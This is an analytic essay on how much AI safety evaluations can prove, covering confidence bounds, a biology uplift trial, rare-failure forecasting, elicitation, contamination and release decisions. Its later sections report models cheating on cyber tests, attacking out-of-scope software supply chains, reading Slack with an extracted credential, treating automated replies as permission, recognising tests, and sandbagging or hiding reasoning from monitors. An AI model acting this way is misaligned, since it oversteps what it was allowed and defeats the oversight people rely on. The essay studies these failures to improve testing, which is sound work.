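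Measuring a test's sensitivity directly would require models already known to be dangerous. Even if a developer had ten such models and its test caught eight, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity would run from 44% to 97%, which covers nearly the whole range from a poor test to an excellent one.

A second test helps if it misses dangerous models for different reasons than the first. If it had the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its blind spots were unrelated to the first test's, a second clean result would lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 1.2% to about 0.3%. If every dangerous model that passes the first test also passes the second, a second clean result does not lower that chance.

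Testers may prefer to publish only the upper bound, both to be cautious and to avoid the argument about priors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper about events that are possible but have not yet happened, argues that this can mislead when someone uses the bound in a later calculation, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose a developer has tested one model 300 times and another 3,000 times, with no failures in either. If it treated the bounds as estimates, it would conclude that the first model is ten times as dangerous as the second, although it has seen neither of them fail.

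Evaluators who claim to know nothing beforehand still have to choose a prior, because there is more than one standard way to represent ignorance. After 300 trials without a failure, a flat prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, gives an expected failure rate of 1 in 302. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 1 in 602.

### A trial with people in it

When a test compares two groups of people, how much a clean result proves depends on the test's statistical power. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices in a biology laboratory. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble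 building a virus from its genetic sequence.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off. Nobody taught either group the laboratory techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was the number who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five people in the internet-only group (6.6%) and four in the language-model group (5.2%) completed all three.

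It would be a mistake to report this as a finding that the models did not help. Alderson (2004) discusses this mistake in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal. Researchers make it when they call a study "negative" even though it may have been too small to exclude an important difference.

From pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to finish the tasks. They calculated that about 75 people in each group would give them a 90% chance of detecting such a gap. The tasks proved much harder than planned, and far fewer people finished in either group. Since five people in the internet group succeeded, 13 of the 77 people in the language-model group would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level on Fisher's exact test, which the researchers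 used.

Chance would also have affected both counts. For the trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result, the models would have had to raise the true success rate from 6.6% to about 22%, more than tripling it. Hong and colleagues' own estimates are slightly more favorable. They put the chance of a significant result at 73% if the models tripled the odds of success, and at 36% if the models doubled them, which would have meant a success rate of about 12%. So even if the models had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, the trial would probably have missed it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate, the trial would have needed nearly 300 people in each group, and to detect a rise of 40%, well over 1,000.

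The confidence interval is more informative than the result of "no significant difference". The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with the models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half, but not with the models quadrupling it.

A developer could honestly say that the trial excluded the effect it was designed to find, and a critic could honestly dispute that, because the answer depends on whether the effect is expressed as a difference or a ratio. The researchers were looking for a gain of about 22 percentage points. The data exclude a difference that large, since a standard interval runs from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. Expressed as a ratio, the effect they were looking for was slightly more than a doubling, which lies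 inside the interval for the ratio.

A confidence interval can also exclude the effect researchers hoped to find but include a smaller one that still matters. In a 2004 letter to the same journal, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, Altman and Bland criticised a trial that had concluded that removing patients' adenoids was not effective against ear infections. The researchers were looking for a 25% absolute reduction in risk, and their interval still included a reduction of 18%. A small effect could also matter in the laboratory trial, where a gain of 7 points would double the number of novices who completed the core tasks.

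Other results from the trial suggest that language models may have helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The language-model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.3, or roughly nine novices in a hundred finishing instead of seven.

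The pooled estimate deserves less weight than a planned one because the researchers turned to it after too few people had finished for the main comparison to be informative, though other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar pooled results. The results suggest that language models of mid-2025 probably helped these novices a little, and that a huge benefit on these tasks is unlikely. The trial cannot exclude a doubling, and it sets no upper limit for later models or for people who are better at using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating its results as a worst-case estimate.

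### Where testing runs out

Engineers who certify flight-control software have faced the problem of rare failures for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies side by side would still wait 114 years, on average, to see one fail.

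Testers also fix the bugs they find, so one could try to extrapolate a program's future failure rate from its improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

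The returns diminish because the bugs that cause the most failures are usually the first to show themselves. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also worked out what a spell without failures is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another t hours is

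t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand clean hours therefore give a 50% chance that the next thousand will also be clean, and a 10% chance that the next nine thousand will be. To have a 50% chance of a billion clean hours, someone must first observe a billion clean hours. For the 300 clean trials, the same formula gives a chance of about 1 in 33,000 that the next 10 million uses will all be clean.

An observer can be more confident in the system after a clean test if they started with a strong and justified belief that it is reliable. But in an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, and can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in those odds before testing, so the test adds very little to their confidence.

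A developer might look for such a prior in its track record. If n earlier products of the same process have all succeeded, and the observer knew nothing about the failure rate beforehand, the chance that the next one fails is 1/(n + 2). A developer whose last 18 models had all been safe would get the 5% prior in the running example. However, the rule assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and developers build new AI models to do things the old ones could not.

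Computing became much cheaper over the next two decades, so testers could simulate far longer runs. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that this had relaxed the statistical limit, but found that it made other doubts more important, such as whether testers can trust the apparatus and the method for deciding if each output is correct. Deciding this is a practical difficulty for language models, because a person or another model has to judge every answer. If the judge recognises only half of the harmful answers, the bound after a clean test is 6/n instead of 3/n. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

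Butler and Finelli found that testing can establish very low failure rates for a system that receives few inputs and that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month, and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing are enough. This might apply to a model that a company uses for a few hundred decisions a year, but not to a popular chatbot, which receives a huge number of inputs.

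### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Deployed language models answer billions of queries a day, whereas a typical evaluation has hundreds or thousands. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to make up for this difference by getting more information from each query. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply if the user sends it again. The team therefore measured how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, not just whether it did so in one attempt.

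Most of these probabilities were tiny, but a few queries were much more effective than the rest, and the danger lies mainly with those. Among 1,000 queries, the best one gives an idea of what the top 0.1% can do. A deployment with 100,000 queries will probably include some from the top 0.001%, which the testers may never have seen. The researchers' method predicts how effective those would be in three steps:

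1. Convert each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and compare each with the logarithm of n, where one query in n scores at least that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back into a probability.

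To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small samples, and compared them with the results in larger sets. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the probability for the most effective of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, they did so 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the top ten. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a model that it should have fixed.

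Those results used a shortcut, the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and looked for a keyword that signalled useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best query would work more than half the time. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was very effective, because small chances add up over many attempts.

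A developer that sees no failures in 1,000 queries can thus learn more than it could from the rule of three alone. If the model came close to complying with several of the queries, the forecast will be worse than the clean record suggests, and the developer can act before anyone gets a harmful answer. But unlike the rule of three, the forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so a different sample can shift it noticeably. The researchers tested their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would go a thousand times further than anything they tested.

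Like the rule of three, the forecast assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. The experiments did not model attackers who learn from their failures, as real ones do. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it to later work.

### What a report has to state

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, guidance for people who assess medical studies, recommends two questions for anyone who reads that a treatment had no serious side effects. How thoroughly did the researchers look, and how many patients did they study, for how long? A reader of an AI evaluation needs similar information, and four figures supply most of it:

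- The number of trials, including how many were independent. For an experiment on people, this means the size of each group and how many in each succeeded.
- The size of effect the testers were looking for, such as a failure rate or a gain in novices' success that would be too high to accept. They should fix it before the test, since afterwards it is tempting to choose an effect that the data happen to exclude.
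- The power of the test to detect an effect of that size. If the success rate in the comparison group differs from what the testers expected, they need to recalculate it, as Hong and colleagues did.
- The confidence bound, both as a ratio and as a difference where there are two groups, along with what it would mean for the number of uses the developer expects.

A developer that publishes a probability that its model is dangerous should also state its prior and the test sensitivity it assumed, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own values.

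For the 300 refusals, a developer might write that its testers ran 300 independent trials and saw no failures. It could add that they were looking for a failure rate of 0.1% or more, that they had a 26% chance of seeing a failure if the rate was 0.1%, and that the true rate could be as high as 1%. A reader could then work out that the testers needed about ten times as many trials.

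## Why a well-sized test can still miss the danger

Running ten times as many trials reduces random error, but not an error that every trial shares. If testers phrase all their requests in a way that the model always refuses, thousands more trials won't show whether it would comply with a different phrasing. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a flaw of this kind prevents a test from detecting the danger. The test's sensitivity, or its chance of detecting a danger that exists, then cannot exceed 80%, however many trials the testers run.

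### Weak elicitation

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a large error of this sort. On the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model a better *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and act on what it finds. The model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A developer with a threshold of 50% would have cleared the model on the first result, and a thousand more runs with the old scaffold would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

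Refusals can also hide an ability, though testers can correct for them more easily. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge that someone making a biological threat might lack. Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. But it had declined to answer many of the questions fully, and when OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%.

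That correction is deliberately pessimistic. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which assumes that the model would do as well on them as on the rest. That method would give Astra a score of about 86% on the 60 questions. Astra's uncorrected score is below the threshold, but either correction puts it above.

An assessor should suspect weak elicitation if scores change a lot with the prompt, the tools or the number of attempts, or if a model fails for a reason unrelated to the danger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw such a failure when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on simulated computer networks. The model could not complete Cooling Tower, a network centred on the systems that run physical equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking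 those systems. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI's tests of other models similarly could not distinguish a lack of hacking skill from an inability to keep to a plan through a long attack.

A second team can check whether a test score is close to the model's limit by trying to beat it with the same model. If they beat it easily, the first team's score was far below that limit.

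### Gains after the test

AISI's result on Cooling Tower soon went out of date. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it. Anthropic had not released a new model under a new name, so anyone relying on the earlier result might not have realised that it no longer applied.

A model can also improve without any change to its weights if users spend more on running it. AISI allowed the first version of Mythos Preview 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit. In a later post, AISI reported that raising the limit changes how capable models appear and how fast the field seems to be advancing. If a score is still rising at the limit, assessors know that it understates the model's ability, but not by how much.

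Further training can also restore abilities that a developer tried to leave out. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not survive fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). A test of the filtered model at release measures what it can do before anyone retrains it. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues make it a research priority to test open-weight models after deliberately retraining them for harm.

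An assessor can allow for some of these gains by plotting scores against budget, looking at how much earlier scaffolds raised scores, and giving the result an expiry date. A developer that expects a better scaffold within six months should not rely on today's score for a year.

### Tasks that are too easy or too short

When a model gets nearly everything on a test right, the test can no longer show how much more the model could do. By May 2026 the newest models were beginning to exceed the limits of AISI's cyber tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used to assess its High threshold in cybersecurity because models had reached the top of both.

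Short tasks can show that a model is able to carry out each step of an attack, but not that it would keep going for two days. AISI spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

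The earlier GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but took a median of 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Testers who stopped each run after 24 hours would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures.

Zero Energy may also have made the models look more dangerous than they are. A misconfigured router let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, and no security staff were watching the network. AISI still regards the results as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities, because the models devised techniques it had not seen in earlier tests.

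METR's main measure of ability is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and more runs would not settle which is right, because the difference comes from the scoring rule.

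Models cheat often enough to matter in other tests too. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least sometimes, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. AISI counts a model as cheating if it takes an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the goal.

Assessors can reasonably score these runs in more than one way. A model that finds the answer key has not shown that it could do the task, so counting the run as a success would overstate its ability. But if it broke into another machine to get the key, counting the run as a failure would hide a dangerous skill. The assessor should publish the estimate under each scoring rule and check whether the decision depends on which rule is used. With a threshold of 40 hours, for example, the model would be cleared under METR's lowest estimate but not under the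 other two.

### Contaminated tests

A test is *contaminated* if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. In a test of ability, this usually makes the model look more capable than it is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled.

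OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Contamination may have inflated the perfect score, but it did not account for Astra's ability to find and use flaws.

In a test of behaviour, contamination makes a model look safer than it is. A model trained to avoid a particular kind of misbehaviour may avoid it in the test but misbehave in another way elsewhere. OpenAI reduced this problem by writing two of its behaviour tests after Astra had finished training. In one, a second model had just blocked an action by Astra, and Astra never tried to get round the block. In the other, Astra looked for a way round barriers such as an "access denied" error in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

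Testers can also leak an answer by accident. In one OpenAI biology test, a model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing that only one would. Some interim versions of the model worked out that there was only one from the name of a setting in the test environment. OpenAI discovered the leak by reading transcripts and has retired the test. Testers can also check for such problems by writing new questions of the same difficulty. If the model scores much lower on the new questions, contamination is a likely reason.

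### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well only because it has worked out that it is being tested. Researchers look for signs of this *evaluation awareness* in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run.

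Newer figures are higher in some tests. In Apollo's tests, whose results OpenAI published, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. But when OpenAI simulated its own employees' coding work, the rates were only 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. These figures come from different tests and do not form a single trend, but the gap between them suggests that awareness depends partly on how artificial the test looks.

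Suppose a model refuses all 300 dangerous requests in a test, but recognises the test in 50.6% of trials and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 148 or so trials provide evidence about its behaviour outside tests, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to 2%. Testers could make up for that with more trials. But if the model recognised the test every time and mentioned it only half the time, none of the 300 trials would be informative, and adding more would not help.

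The second case is a concern because a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. These findings come largely from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show that Astra can do this but provide much less evidence about whether it would do so unprompted.

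OpenAI tried to account for the models' awareness of being tested in its simulation of coding work. Across all 54,218 tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra received 57% fewer, so its advantage did not depend on the suspicions it voiced. OpenAI also asked another model to tell real transcripts from simulated ones. That model mistook Astra's simulated transcript for the real one 42.6% of the time; a rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

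Apollo was more cautious about its own results, which came from only three days of testing Astra. Because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### Two tests of Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI and AISI published results that appear to contradict each other. Both tested whether Astra, when given a hard hacking task, would attack something outside the task. OpenAI saw no attempts. AISI saw *supply chain attacks* in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In a supply chain attack, an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people install.

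| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark | Difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed |
| Out-of-bounds target | Two services planted in the test's own infrastructure | Open-source software on a simulated internet |
| What the rate measures | Attacks on the planted services | Completed supply chain attacks |
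| Astra | 0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |

Both tests measured the model without the filters that would normally block hacking, so safeguards do not explain the difference. Neither result is therefore an estimate of how often the public version of Astra would do this.

The two tests offered different ways to cheat. In OpenAI's test, Astra could attack the infrastructure around the problem. OpenAI had not trained the model on planted targets of this kind, but it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and that training seems to have carried over. In AISI's test, a model could get around the problem by going through other people's software, over an internet connection that seemed to have been left on by accident. A model could have learned to avoid the first kind of target without learning to avoid the second.

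Small changes in the instructions also had a large effect. In an earlier round of AISI's test, which OpenAI included in its system card, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

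Sol looks far more dangerous than Astra in OpenAI's test, but less dangerous in AISI's. This may be because AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, so it reflects skill as well as willingness. A weaker model might be just as willing to attack but fail more often.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested complicates both results. AISI considers this the main limitation of its test, since Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that its targets were fake, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence about what it would do to real systems. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions, and Astra could make the same mistake. In OpenAI's test, suspicion could instead make a model behave better than it otherwise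 would.

The results are therefore compatible if each is read as a rate for one kind of situation. OpenAI says in its system card that its result of zero is only limited evidence about other tasks, and Astra did overstep in the company's other tests. In the simulated coding work, for example, it extracted a service's secret credential and used it to read Slack messages without asking. An assessor should not average the two rates, because nobody knows how often real users will create each situation. AISI's finding is enough to reject the claim that Astra stays within its limits in general, despite OpenAI's clean result.

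### Harms nobody thought to test

Both tests came after real incidents. OpenAI designed its test after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and AISI based its test on cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. Evaluators are good at turning a known failure into a test, but finding failures no earlier model has shown "remains an urgent and open technical question", AISI concluded, as quoted by Help Net Security.

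Evaluators have to think of a harm before they can test for it. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that human experts would miss and so would not know to ask about. Developers can also lack a test for a harm they have already noticed. OpenAI is developing ways to measure whether its agents contact each other without being asked. It acknowledges that its published measurements leave out such contact between agents working for the same user in the same coding tool, even though it has seen this internally.

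Broad tests help somewhat. OpenAI's simulation of coding work covered whatever its employees had happened to ask for, and a monitor sorted the model's misbehaviour into 11 categories. The simulation showed that Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did, although the total number of flags had fallen. A narrow test of some other behaviour would have missed this. But people chose the categories, so a new kind of misconduct could still fall outside them.

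An assessor could roughly estimate how much such tests miss by listing the last ten serious incidents and counting how many involved a danger that some test covered at the time. If only four did, a clean result on every existing test should not reassure anyone very much.

### Whether a test can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have found the best combination of prompt, scaffold and budget. A model may also learn a missing skill from material a user gives it. They conclude that a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, cannot rest on evaluators' failure to demonstrate an ability.

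They make an exception in principle for misuse. A developer does not need to know everything a model could do, only what an attacker could get out of it. If evaluators are better than attackers at eliciting abilities, their failure to find a danger is good evidence that the attackers will fail too. Evaluators who have versions of the model that do not refuse can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a government. Evaluators also lose much of their advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

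Developers can build on this exception by trying harder to elicit the model's capabilities, bringing in outside testers, and keeping a safety margin, which means acting while the model's score is still some distance below the dangerous level. Each measure narrows the gap between what testers find and what the model can do.

How much outside testers add depends on the resources they have. AISI found behaviour in Astra that OpenAI's own test had missed. But when Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's hacking ability, it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts then described a working attack by Astra on the official release of a widely used browser, which took 41 hours and used up to 64 copies of the model. If OpenAI had treated Irregular's result as an upper limit, it would have underestimated Astra.

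A margin is only as reliable as the estimate of how much later elicitation will raise scores. If better scaffolds typically raise scores by half, a developer who considers a score of 60% dangerous can act at 40%. A margin wide enough for the jump from 5% to 71% would flag almost every model, including many that are harmless. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that warning signs will arrive in time. Developers often test for simpler skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, but a single improvement in training or scaffolding could produce both at once.

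The reply is therefore strongest when the model is weak and the attacker is an amateur. It is much weaker when the model might act on its own, because the model could use abilities that evaluators failed to draw out. Evaluators cannot easily train a model to reveal a skill that no human has, since they have no examples to train it on. Tests that tempt a model to misbehave can expose one that does, but they cannot show that a well-behaved model is safe, because it may have recognised the test.

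## Weighing reversibility, delay and the cost of caution

When tests cannot establish the limits of a model's capabilities, the developer has to decide whether to release it, wait or hold it back while some chance of danger remains. Advice to be cautious is of limited help because it can mean very different things. Some versions only rule out using a lack of proof as an excuse for ignoring a risk, while others would stop almost any release.

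### What precaution asks for

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules for dealing with threats that science has not confirmed. Governments adopted the best-known version at the 1992 Earth Summit, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. They agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This rules out one reason for delay but requires little else, since a government can still decline to act because a measure would cost too much. If the Rio version applied to AI, a company could not defend a release merely by pointing out that nobody had proved the model dangerous, but it could still argue that the available safeguards cost more than they were worth.

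Under the European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate the science as fully as they can. If the risk is still too uncertain to determine, they may act, but the measure must be proportionate and consistent with how they treat similar cases. They must also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and review the measure as evidence arrives. They should be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. A regulator that followed this procedure could make a developer hold back a model, but only provisionally, and it should have some idea of who would do the further tests.

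Stronger versions of the precautionary principle reverse the burden of proof. The UN General Assembly's 1982 World Charter for Nature states that activities should not proceed when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by scientists, lawyers and environmental activists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Governments already do this for medicines and pesticides, whose makers need approval before they can sell them. The European Commission accepted the practice for such products but declined to make it a general rule.

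How much a reversed burden of proof demands of developers depends on the standard of proof. No developer could show that a model carries no risk, since even 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 1%. A developer might be able to show that the risk is below a stated level. Under that standard, reversing the burden mainly determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The developer has to wait, whereas under the usual rule the public bears the risk.

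### Why waiting can be worth something

Economists have a separate argument for caution that needs no special principle. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner deciding whether to develop a wild area without knowing how valuable it would be if left alone. The planner can put off development until next year but cannot get the wilderness back after developing it. If better information about the area's value will arrive in the meantime, preserving it leaves the planner free to act on that information, an advantage that simply comparing the average benefits of developing and preserving would miss.

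Arrow and Fisher called the missing part *quasi-option value*, now often shortened to *option value*. Even a planner who is indifferent to risk should count it. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible course too often.

Waiting has this value only if the decision is hard to undo and evidence will arrive that could change it. A developer that waits six months without running any new tests loses six months of use and learns nothing. Some evidence comes only from use, such as the signs of emotional dependence on ChatGPT that appeared on Reddit. A developer that withholds its model may therefore never learn how the public would use it, whereas Arrow and Fisher's planner can learn about the wilderness without building on it.

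### A worked example

In the running example, 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those and clears 90% of the safe ones. Releasing the model now brings 80 units of benefit, and releasing it after a test brings 70, because users have to wait. If the model is dangerous and the release is irreversible, the harm is 2,000 of the same units. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured their equivalents for a real model.

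Releasing now has an expected value of

80 − 0.05 × 2,000 = −20.

Never releasing is worth 0, so a developer that considered only these two options would shelve the model. If it tests first and releases only on a clean result, it has an 86.5% chance of releasing, and a 1% chance of releasing a model that is dangerous. That gives

0.865 × 70 − 0.01 × 2,000 ≈ 40.6.

All of the 40.6 is option value, because without the test the best choice would be to do nothing. Compared with releasing now, testing first avoids 80 units of expected harm but loses about 19 units of expected benefit, because it delays release and holds back some models.

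Now suppose that the developer can withdraw access as soon as something goes wrong, which holds the harm to 200. Releasing now is worth 70, and testing first is worth 58.6. With a weaker test, one that catches only 40% of dangerous models, the irreversible case looks different again:

| Choice | Irreversible, harm 2,000 | Access can be withdrawn, harm 200 | Irreversible, test catches only 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
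| Release now | −20 | 70 | −20 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test first, release if clean | 40.6 | 58.6 | 2.0 |

Reducing the harm from 2,000 to 200 units makes releasing the model immediately better than testing it first, although the model is just as likely to be dangerous. The two options are equally good when the harm is about 486 units. If the model can be withdrawn, the test is also of no use to the developer. A flagged model has about a 30% chance of being dangerous, so its expected harm is 59 units, still less than the 70 units of benefit it would bring. A developer trying to maximise net benefit would release it whatever the test showed, and so should not wait for the result.

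Halving the test's sensitivity removes nearly all the value of waiting. At 2 units, testing first is barely better than shelving the model, and a slightly longer delay would make it the worse option. A developer that justifies a delay by promising to test therefore needs some evidence that the test would find the danger. A weak test can be the worst choice if it leads people to accept a release they would otherwise have refused.

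People are most likely to dispute the 5% prior, but in the irreversible case, testing first with the better test remains the best choice for any prior between about 1.1% and 14%. Below that range the developer should release the model at once, and above it the developer should not release it even after a clean result.

A developer may bear little of the harm in this calculation. If it received the full benefit of a release but expected to bear only a tenth of the harm, it would count the harm of an irreversible release as 200, the same as for a reversible one, and would release without testing.

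### Publishing a model's weights

The closest parallel to Arrow and Fisher's development project is an *open-weight release*, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, run and modify. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on such models, emphasises that nobody can contain them after release and that users can retrain them to get round their safeguards. A developer that discovers a danger a month later can delete its own copy but not anyone else's, and the filters on its own servers do not apply to copies that other people run.

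Users like open weights partly because their release cannot be reversed. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines keeps its patients' data there and need not worry that the developer will raise the price or switch the model off. Outside researchers can examine the model for as long as they like. A developer that kept the power to recall the model could not offer all of these benefits.

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, but it does not always cause large or lasting harm. A new release adds little harm if someone has already published a model that is just as good at helping attackers, and the danger fades if defenders adapt. CFG rejects a general choice between open and closed models and proposes tiers in which openness depends on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

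### DeepSeek's conditions

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for publishing its models' weights, put conditions of this kind in writing in December 2026. It posted a summary of its systemic risk policy on 3 December, but the document was gone from its website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Guancha worked from copies that users had saved. News reports agree on the main terms, but the document's disappearance makes it unclear whether DeepSeek considers itself bound by them.

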